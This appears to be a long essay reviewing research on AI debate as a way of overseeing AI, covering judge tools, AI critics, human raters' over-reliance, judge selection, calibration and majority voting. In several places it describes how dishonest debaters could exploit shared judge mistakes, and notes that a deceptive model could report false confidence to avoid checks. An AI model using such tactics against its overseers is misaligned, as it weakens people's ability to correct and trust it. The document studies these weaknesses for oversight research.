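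A 2026 experiment with AI judges suggests that a few badly chosen checks can be worse than none. It used 106 questions about three invented worlds, each with a page-long description. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B could read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could not read it, but could check a statement by asking a separate model whether the description supported it, and that model could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, and the other was a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

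| Look-ups allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each percentage comes from 318 debates, except the one for twenty look-ups, which comes from 39. The dishonest debater won none of those 39, but its true win rate could still be as high as about 7%, so the experiment cannot show that twenty look-ups are better than none.

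The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without look-ups but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true or nearly true statement from the honest debater, and the look-up model marked it false. In one debate, for example, a judge asked whether the text stated that an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether there was a dispute, so the look-up model should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which undermined the honest side. In about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then gave that debater credit for it.

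A better look-up tool might prevent most of the false denials. It would not stop a judge from being swayed by true but irrelevant statements, a mistake people could easily make too. Training debaters could make this worse, because they would learn to fill their arguments with statements that are easy to confirm but prove nothing.

Still, the stronger judge got only about 6 of 318 debates wrong without look-ups, so it had much more room to get worse than to improve. The dishonest debaters may have been unconvincing, and look-ups might help more against better liars.

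It is also unclear how far results from AI judges apply to people. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgements through debate, while weaker AI models did not. The closest evidence from people comes from Recchia and colleagues, who found that online research did not help people do better than the AI they were checking. However, those people had no debaters to point out which facts mattered.

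The judge has less to interpret when a tool tests the answer itself, for example by running a program to see whether it works. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists such tests among the main ways AI judges use tools, along with finding outside knowledge and making evidence easier to inspect. But many leaf claims in AI research can't be tested this way, so the judge may need someone to suggest what to check.

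### An AI critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies whether an AI critic can do this. One model solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem and the solution, so the critic has no hidden source to reveal. In the comparison, the first model defends its solution without a critic.

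The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, though one of these gains fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings.

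The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues looked for signs of checking in transcripts where the judge had reached the right verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge checked the solution for itself in at least 88% of these debates. In the other two, the judges checked less often when there was a critic. The rate fell from 82% to 31% for one judge and from 67% to 53% for the other. These judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

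*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected totals smaller than n, the number of points. The judge tried the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so a tree with three points needs a total of at least 5. The judge worked through the case of three points and a total of 3, saw that the program wrongly accepted it, and changed its verdict.

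In the failed example, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks and wrote that the program had a special rule for zero, but there was no such rule. The judge had all the information it needed, but it rejected the objection with high confidence because it had not looked at the code.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell whether either alone would have been enough. If a critic is no better than the judge, even careful checking may help little.

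The critics were also free to agree or disagree with a solution, and nobody had trained them to mislead the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's. That is a good result when the critic is honest, but a judge who matches an honest critic this closely might also follow a dishonest one, which the experiment does not test.

In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Showing human judges only these two items would save them a good deal of reading, although later replies may still matter if the critic's first message is misleading.

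### AI assistance for human raters

Human judges could use an AI assistant in much the same way, but they might over-rely on it, following it when it is wrong and doing worse than they would have done alone. They might also under-rely on it, failing to use its help when it is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

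Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described work at Google DeepMind on this problem in 2024, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report the experiments in detail in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

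Jain and colleagues concentrated on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, because a developer would have little reason to ask people about sentences the assistant could already judge reliably. It was right on only 60.5% of the 280, and people did better. The researchers then compared ten groups of about 72 participants each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table compares three of the groups on these 280 sentences.

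| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict made judges much more accurate when the assistant was right, but so much less accurate when it was wrong that overall accuracy hardly changed. Seeing only the quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = .023).

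Participants read in several places that the assistant could be misleading, but they still over-relied on it and made mistakes. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered to double participants' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but this did not reduce over-reliance either. Confirmation bias may be part of the reason.

One group saw two complete outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, which is close to a one-turn debate. Seeing both removed the over-reliance, but even when the assistant's usual verdict was right, participants did no better than the unassisted group. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group, though not significantly below the unassisted group's. This was a rather poor test of debate, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and participants had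 twice as much text to read as any other group. They may have ignored the text.

Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic's opinion helped. The results may differ because their successful critics were better at the task than the judges they advised, while Jain and colleagues' assistant was worse than the participants on the sentences studied. An assistant's conclusion is useful if the assistant is clearly better at the task, but if it is worse, its evidence may be the only part worth showing. On most safety questions, nobody has an answer key to show whether the assistant is better than the judge.

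The right tool can also change as people improve. In a later round, participants who had become more practised correctly judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences without help. The quotations no longer gave them a significant advantage on the difficult sentences. Showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate (p = .004).

Even so, people and AI together did better than either alone. Jain and colleagues used the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen its quotations. This gave 91.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of those people had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain. The method also relies on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. That was roughly true here, but a deceptive model could report high confidence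 in particular answers to keep people from checking them.

Any assistant's errors also affect the verdict. This one sometimes chose poor evidence, but it had no incentive to favour a particular side. In debate training, each debater would gain by learning what the assistant tends to select.

### More time

Extra time might help judges who miss something or decide too soon. In the New York experiment, judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the failed debates. In 25% they had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other, and in 8% they stopped immediately after changing their minds. (There were only about 24 failed debates, so 25% is six of them.)

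The scoring system only slightly discouraged long debates. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the debate. A judge whose 95% confidence is well calibrated can expect to lose about 0.29 points because of the remaining doubt, so another round is worthwhile if it recovers more than 0.05 of those points. But when these judges reported at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time. This overconfidence would have made another round seem less useful than it was.

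Giving people more time has not worked well. Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds in their pilot and found almost no effect on accuracy. In their main experiment, workers who took longer were no more accurate than those who answered quickly. Two minutes is very little time for a 5,000-word story, but Recchia and colleagues' participants had far longer and still did not beat the AI.

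Longer debates don't reliably help judges either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with AI judges, and accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. Their strongest judge's accuracy stayed about the same as debates went on, while weaker judges got worse. Human judges might differ, since 44% of those who answered a survey said more than three rounds would be useful.

The New York researchers suggest a more limited change: making judges wait at least one more round after the first, or after they change their minds. The extra time would go to cases where the other side has not yet had a chance to reply. According to AISI's agenda, more time per judgement has to be weighed against having fewer judgements to train on, for human raters in general. An efficient judge would decide very easy and very hard cases quickly and spend longer on those in between, but it is an open question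 whether people can learn to tell them apart.

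## Who should judge?

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to reconsider when a debater points out the bias could reach better verdicts than they would alone, but one who gladly accepts anything that confirms the bias would teach the debaters to supply more of it. If this is right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and backfires below it, and a modest improvement in the judges could change what training rewards. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and warned that it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many.

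Irving and Askell thought that researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges" of debate, an idea they drew from forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions, and the benefit was still there one to two years later.

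Candidates can be tested on debates about questions with known answers, keeping those who most often side with the truth, but a short test mostly rewards luck. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and each judges 20 debates. The top ten will average about 87% by chance, then fall back to 70% in the real work. With 100 debates each, the top ten would still average about 78%, and the test would take each candidate about 18 hours at 11 minutes per debate, the average in Rahman et al.'s experiment. Testing only the chosen judges again on new debates, and trusting only their second score, takes less time.

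The debaters in the test also need to lie well. Irving and Askell point out that an expert debater may have practised only telling the truth, so a judge who detects that expert's lies could still believe those of a trained AI.

On questions without known answers, one suggestion is to compare a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had more time. Each comparison favours candidates who share the errors of whoever sets the standard. If 80% of people get some kind of claim wrong, keeping only the candidates who agree with the majority will remove the 20% who get it right, and every remaining judge will make the same mistake.

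Nobody seems to have run an equivalent of the forecasting project for debate, one that followed the same judges over many debates and several subjects. The evidence since 2019 comes from separate experiments that bear on particular traits.

### Knowledge of the subject

A developer can measure expertise by qualifications or, better, by how often candidates answer questions in the field correctly without help. Judges need some knowledge just to follow the dispute. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between computer scientists over whether two classes of problem are probably the same. The layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never corrected the mistake because they didn't know about it. In a later debate on a different question, Irving and Askell let a lay judge ask for clarification throughout, and all the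 judges who read the transcript picked the truthful side. An expert judge would probably not have needed to ask.

However, experts also learn the mistakes of their field. If AI researchers all trust a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, they will all accept claims based on it, and debaters will learn to make such claims. A test for judges written by the same researchers won't reveal the problem, because its answer key will contain the same mistake. A better test would use findings that looked sound when published but later failed, provided the candidates don't know that they failed.

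Experts may also depart from the task they were given. *Judge AI* (2026) used an AI model to repeat some experiments in which professional judges had decided cases. The model applied precedent more accurately than the professionals did, and its strict approach closely matched that of students who had taken part in the same experiments. Lawyers have long disagreed about when a judge should look beyond the rules, so the professionals didn't necessarily decide badly. But in a debate, the developer needs to know which instruction the judges are following, and experienced people may be more inclined to substitute their own.

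### Prior beliefs

Rahman et al. provide the most detailed evidence on judges' prior beliefs. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

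Each judge first gave a verdict and a confidence rating. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o then argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question them in each round. In the consultancies, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The AIs could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources, which the judges could not open. Afterwards the judges gave a second verdict. The table shows their accuracy before and after the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

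| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Rahman et al. emphasise larger figures for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7), but these are the differences between final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. The difference for mainstream judges is large mainly because consultancy made them less accurate, and the difference for sceptics is not statistically significant (p = .2).

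In consultancy sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up right only 29% of the time, against 47% for sceptics. When the consultant argued for the right answer, the figures were 86% and 82%. So the sceptics did better mainly because they were harder to mislead, perhaps because they are slower to trust any adviser. That caution helps a judge who hears only one side, but it may matter less in a debate, where an opponent challenges the argument. After the debates the two groups were about equally accurate, but the test of whether debate narrows the difference between belief groups was inconclusive (p = .13).

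The survey also predicted judges' accuracy poorly. Before they had any help, the sceptics were only 2 to 4 points less accurate than the mainstream judges, since someone who is wrong about vaccines in general can still be right about a particular kind of mask. A developer who wants judges with different starting points would do better to ask about the kinds of claim they will judge than about their general outlook. But people who know that a survey decides who gets hired may give the answers they think will get them the work.

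The debates had more practised and more carefully selected judges than the consultancies, which may account for some of debate's 10-point overall advantage. All 68 people judged consultancies first. Rahman et al. then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 7-point gain from before to after a debate does not depend on the comparison with consultancy, but those 51 judges were picked from 650 people, and a random group might not achieve it.

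### AI judges with human-like personas

Rahman et al. also had GPT-4o judge debates using personas based on the real participants' age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. These AI judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona was right in 69.8%.

Rahman et al. take this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI. I would be more cautious about using them in place of people. With personas, the AI judges agreed with the corresponding humans on 66.1% of debate verdicts, slightly less than without personas (67.9%). Two judges this accurate would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. So the personas made GPT-4o more accurate but no better at imitating those particular people, and a safety case that relies on a simulated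 judge needs the imitation to be good. It is also unclear why a description of someone's age and politics should make a model better at judging medical claims.

### Calibration

A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. In Rahman et al.'s experiment, debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. If we read their confidence ratings as probabilities, the judges did worse before the debate than if they had said 50% every time.

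Debate also corrected less confident judges more often. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, it corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. Carro and colleagues likewise found that judges who began less confident gained more. This is a reason to prefer judges who are unsure when they have little information, although Rahman et al. tested the significance of differences between debate and consultancy, not between confident and unsure judges.

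AISI asks in its research agenda whether giving less weight to poorly calibrated people would improve training. But a perfectly calibrated judge can still be of little use, for example if they are right 60% of the time and always report 60% confidence. Calibration can also fail when the material is misleading, as it did among the most confident judges of Liu and colleagues' detective debates. A trained debater would try to create this kind of misplaced confidence, so a calibration test needs some debates in which the false side is unusually convincing.

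### Attention and training

Reading speed and comprehension questions can identify inattentive people whom approval ratings can miss. Liu and colleagues recruited only people with a 100% approval rate on the recruitment platform, but some still read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a question about the story.

Candidates can easily pass these checks without thinking hard about the argument. They might remember who stole the necklace but miss the gap in the case against the thief. Developers could set a harder test by planting an error in the reasoning and seeing whether the candidate finds it. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest also looking for candidates who check the solution themselves, as the AI judges that benefited from a critic usually did. Judges' attention fades, so developers would have to keep planting errors after choosing the judges. The errors would have to be ones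 that a debater might plausibly try to hide, or judges would learn to spot the tests.

Training in judging arguments is harder to assess because almost nobody has tested it directly. Irving and Askell's suggestions include practice, peer review and mapping how an argument fits together. The most encouraging evidence comes from outside debate. In the Google DeepMind experiments, more practised people judged factual claims more accurately without help. Liu and colleagues gave every participant a practice round with immediate feedback, so their experiment cannot show whether the practice helped.

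A trial should randomly assign some candidates to training, then compare them with the rest on new debates in a different subject. The change of subject matters because Irving and Askell would have little confidence in debate if skill at judging did not transfer. They thought this skill might transfer even where expertise does not, since judging an argument is different from knowing the facts. The trial should also use debaters who can adapt to the training, because if a course teaches every judge to distrust the same fallacies, debaters will learn to use others that all the judges will miss.

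### How far behind the debaters can a judge be?

Even a carefully chosen judge will know less than the debaters, or there would be little need for a debate. In most early experiments, researchers created this gap by hiding a text from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate would also help a judge who saw everything the debaters saw but was less able.

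They used AI models for every role. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The nine sets of questions covered reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. The important comparison was with the judge answering without help, because a debate that does no better has added nothing to what the judge already knew.

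When the debaters could quote from a hidden article, debate beat unaided answering for every judge except Gemma 7B. None of the judges did as well as when they could read the article themselves. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate (p = .037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = .1).
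- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the weakest judge was too weak to learn from the debates, while the strongest had no gap for debate to close. Debate might help judges between these extremes, but even for them the benefit was small or absent. Giving the judges six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking them to reason step by step either made no difference or reduced accuracy. The researchers thought further training on judging debates might work better, because developers had mostly trained these models to answer questions directly.

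Debate looked better when the stronger model argued for the answer it believed. The weaker judges usually accepted that answer, right or wrong, if they heard only a single adviser. When an opponent argued against it, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. Catching wrong answers is probably more important for training, because each one the judge accepts earns a reward.

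All these models are now several generations old, and later results are more encouraging. Carro and colleagues found that people without expertise gained from debate even when nothing was hidden from them, as did some of the AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Kenton and colleagues' results are still a good reason to measure how well candidates judge without a debate before attributing their accuracy to the debate or to a selection procedure.

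Choosing better judges can keep the gap in ability between judges and debaters workable only for a time, because the supply of exceptional people is limited and the debaters will continue to improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best at a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Accuracy or a range of people?

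A developer who picks the highest scorers on a test may end up with people who think alike. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of five small AI judges was right 89.55% of the time. The best jury of three did only slightly better, at 89.61%, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. Human judges may overlap less, but the top scorers on a test will at least share the blind spots it failed to measure. A debater in training can exploit a group with the same blind spot as easily as a single judge.

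Needing many judges makes this worse. Irving and Askell thought that training might need thousands to tens of thousands of people. A developer would have to test 100,000 candidates to find 10,000 judges in the top tenth. Rahman et al.'s initial survey alone cost about $29 for each judge they kept. Choosing a few excellent judges and training a model to imitate them would be much cheaper, but every simulated verdict would then reflect the habits of that small group.

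On factual questions, a developer can accept somewhat less accurate judges if they make different mistakes. The judges need not represent the public, because a false claim about a training run is still false if many people believe it.

Questions of value are different because a dissenting judge may not be mistaken. If people disagree about how much privacy to give up for security, keeping only the judges who agree with some standard settles the question in advance. Irving and Askell hoped that an AI could recognise such disagreements and either choose an action that is reasonable on every view or leave the matter for people to discuss, but it cannot learn where people disagree if its judges were chosen because they agree.

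Buhl and colleagues avoid this part of the trade-off by limiting their safety case to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excluding value judgements. One of their examples asks how a software agent should store information it will need again. The answer may be hard to find, but it does not depend on whose values count. A developer can therefore drop a judge who keeps getting such questions wrong without excluding a legitimate point of view, but still needs judges who make different mistakes.

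The exclusion will be hard to maintain. Buhl and colleagues also imagine a second copy of the system that would help developers prioritise research. Whether to spend the next month preventing sabotage or misuse depends partly on facts about the two risks and partly on how bad one thinks each outcome would be.

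## How many judges are needed, and how should their verdicts be combined?

The simplest way to combine several judges' verdicts on the same debate is a majority vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when such a vote is more reliable than the individual voters and when it is less reliable.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a question with one right and one wrong answer. There are n judges, an odd number so that they cannot tie, and each is right with the same probability p. Their errors are independent, so one judge being wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong.

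The majority is right if more than half of the judges are. The probability of this is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k judges are right.

Suppose seven judges are each independently right 60% of the time. The majority will be right 71% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly four (29.0%), five (26.1%), six (13.1%) or seven (2.8%) of them are right. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. As the number of judges grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%, provided each judge is right more than half the time.

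If p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. Seven judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority 29% of the time, and 101 of them do so about 2% of the time. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) describes the theorem as resting "on a knife's edge" for this reason.

A developer also needs far fewer judges when each one is more accurate. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, it takes about 65 independent judges if each is right 60% of the time, but only seven if each is right 80% of the time. A tool or selection test that raises individual accuracy could therefore greatly reduce the number of judges needed.

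### What a majority vote does to shared mistakes

Putting a judge's overall accuracy into the formula gives the wrong answer if some kinds of claim are harder than others. Suppose every judge is right 90% of the time on three quarters of claims and 20% of the time on the rest. Each judge's overall accuracy is then 72.5%, and the formula gives 90% for a panel of seven. The panel's actual accuracy is 76%, because it is right 99.7% of the time on the easier claims and 3.3% of the time on the harder ones.

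So the panel is slightly more accurate than a single judge overall, but it gives a worse training signal on the harder claims. The extra judges remove most of the random error, but they also make the shared error on these claims almost certain. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, a debater who lies about these claims averages 0.6 per debate with one judge and 0.93 with the panel.

Stylistic tricks can do the same, because they sway many judges at once. If 55% of judges would pick the truth without the trick, and the trick lowers that share by the 8.6 percentage points that Liu and colleagues measured, the chance that a majority of seven judges picks the truth falls from 61% to 42%.

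A panel is much more useful against mistakes that are peculiar to one judge. If one judge believes that 91 is prime, two colleagues who know better will outvote them, which could make judge hacking a good deal harder. Against a single judge who errs on 1% of claims, a liar who can reach 300 claims has about a 95% chance of finding a mistake. With three such judges, the chance that a majority errs on at least one of the 300 falls to about 9% if their errors are independent, but stays at 95% if they all err on the same claims.

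### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The table shows what this means for panels of different sizes.

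| Judges on the panel | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 101 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

If the correlation between judges is r, the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/r, however large the panel. At a correlation of 0.4, that limit is 2.5, and a panel of three reaches two thirds of it.

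*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for a panel of nine AI models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

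Only a small part of this gap came from questions that were hard for all the models. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their errors became more similar. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights.

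People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, so a human panel of any size would be worth at most 6 to 12 independent judges.

But these estimates are probably too generous for debate. The majority of annotators defined the right answer, so if most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counted as correct. Those shared mistakes are the ones a debater would want to exploit. The annotators also had no reason to be misled in the same direction, whereas debate judges all read the same transcript, so a persuasive lie could mislead many of them at once.

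### An experiment with 507 judges

Carro and colleagues were the first to test several ways of combining judges in AI safety debate, in work accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026. They began by measuring how a debate affected individual judges.

They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and the 3D printing of human organs. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. According to the false one, it supported exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft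 will find the false statement more natural.

Participants first said what they believed about the topic in general, and the researchers kept the numbers with true and false beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, once before reading a debate and again afterward. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three rounds, using up to 100 words per turn. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so their advantage came from general knowledge and skill.

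In the basic version, 92 people each judged one debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Those who started with a false general belief improved more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those who started with a true one went from 61.7% to 70.2%.

Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Confidence rose less in the debates, from 58 to 68.

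This is good evidence that a debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that debate makes lay people reliable judges, because 57.6% of 92 people is not clearly better than tossing a coin (the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%). The debate judges also started ten points lower than the consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. The gap of about nine points between the two groups' final accuracies could be due to chance.

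Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. After the debate about supersonic policy, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the result for people who answered about the claim they had seen debated. But the 95% interval (49% to 67%) again includes 50%, so this is only weak evidence that the corrections carry over to other parts of the topic.

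### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Carro and colleagues also checked whether discarding unsure verdicts would help. Among people who had read a debate and answered about the same claim, 61.3% of all verdicts were right. This rose to 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85. But only 27.6% of verdicts reached 85, so a developer using that cut-off would discard almost three quarters of them.

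Discarding unsure verdicts would also skew training towards claims that people find easy to be sure about, and the AI would get little feedback on the rest. A debater with a weak case could escape a loss by leaving the judge unsure. In the detective debates, high confidence was not a sign of accuracy.

### Counting votes and weighing them

To study voting, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from 216 people who had judged debates on the same statements. They worked out what each group's majority verdict would have been from the answers its members gave separately before and after the debate. The table shows these results alongside the others.

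| Method | Before the debate or consultancy | After it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, single judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

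Both kinds of vote improved by 19.4 points after the debate (p = .028 for each), the largest gains in the experiment. Most of this improvement comes from the debate rather than from voting, since the same panels also voted before it. Comparing panels with individuals after the debate is a fairer test of what voting adds. The reported counts imply that 58.6% of the 324 people in the three experiments that supplied the voters were right after the debate. Three independent judges with this accuracy would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, almost exactly the panels' rate, so voting probably added about four points.

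Condorcet's theorem also implies that a majority vote will probably be wrong when each member is more likely to be wrong than right, and the panels illustrate this. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3% on panels where most members held a true belief about the topic, and from 19.4% to 41.7% where most held a false one, so the second group still chose the wrong answer more often than not. On a question without a known answer, a developer would not know which kind of panel they had.

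The weighted vote gave more influence to judges who reported more confidence. It was right for 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for the simple majority. This difference is very weak evidence about which method is better.

There is a good theoretical reason to weight votes, though. If the judges are independent and we know each one's accuracy p, the best possible rule gives each vote a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). In an example from Abramowitz and colleagues, five judges with accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% get weights of 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2. The last judge outweighs the other four together, so the panel should adopt that judge's answer, which is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority.

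The weights do not need to be exact. In the same example, much flatter weights, which let the other four judges overrule the best one if they all agree, still give 89.8% accuracy. A judge who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the rule treats their vote as evidence for the opposite answer. In principle, this could make even a shared mistake useful, but only if the developer already knows which claims people make it on.

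In practice, developers often have only the judges' stated confidence to set the weights. A judge who reports 95% confidence would get a weight of 2.94, about seven times that of a judge who reports 60%. If the first judge is actually right 88% of the time, as the New York University judges were when they reported at least 95%, the weight should be 1.99. Overconfident judges would therefore get too much influence. Besides discounting badly calibrated judges, AISI raises the option of discounting only the verdicts a judge is less sure of. Either way, weighting changes debaters' incentives, because a debater who cannot persuade most of the panel may still win by making one member very sure.

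The debaters argued assigned statements, so these votes also don't test how a panel copes with a liar who can steer the debate towards a claim that the whole panel would misjudge.

### Does it help if judges talk to each other?

After reading a debate and giving a verdict, 127 people discussed it in online chats of two to four people. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. After the discussion, six people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and seven switched from right to wrong, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. These counts make a benefit of more than about five percentage points unlikely. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

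Another 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, each of which defended one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance, and confidence again rose by five points. If a developer wants to use confidence to weight or filter verdicts, it seems best to record it before the judges talk.

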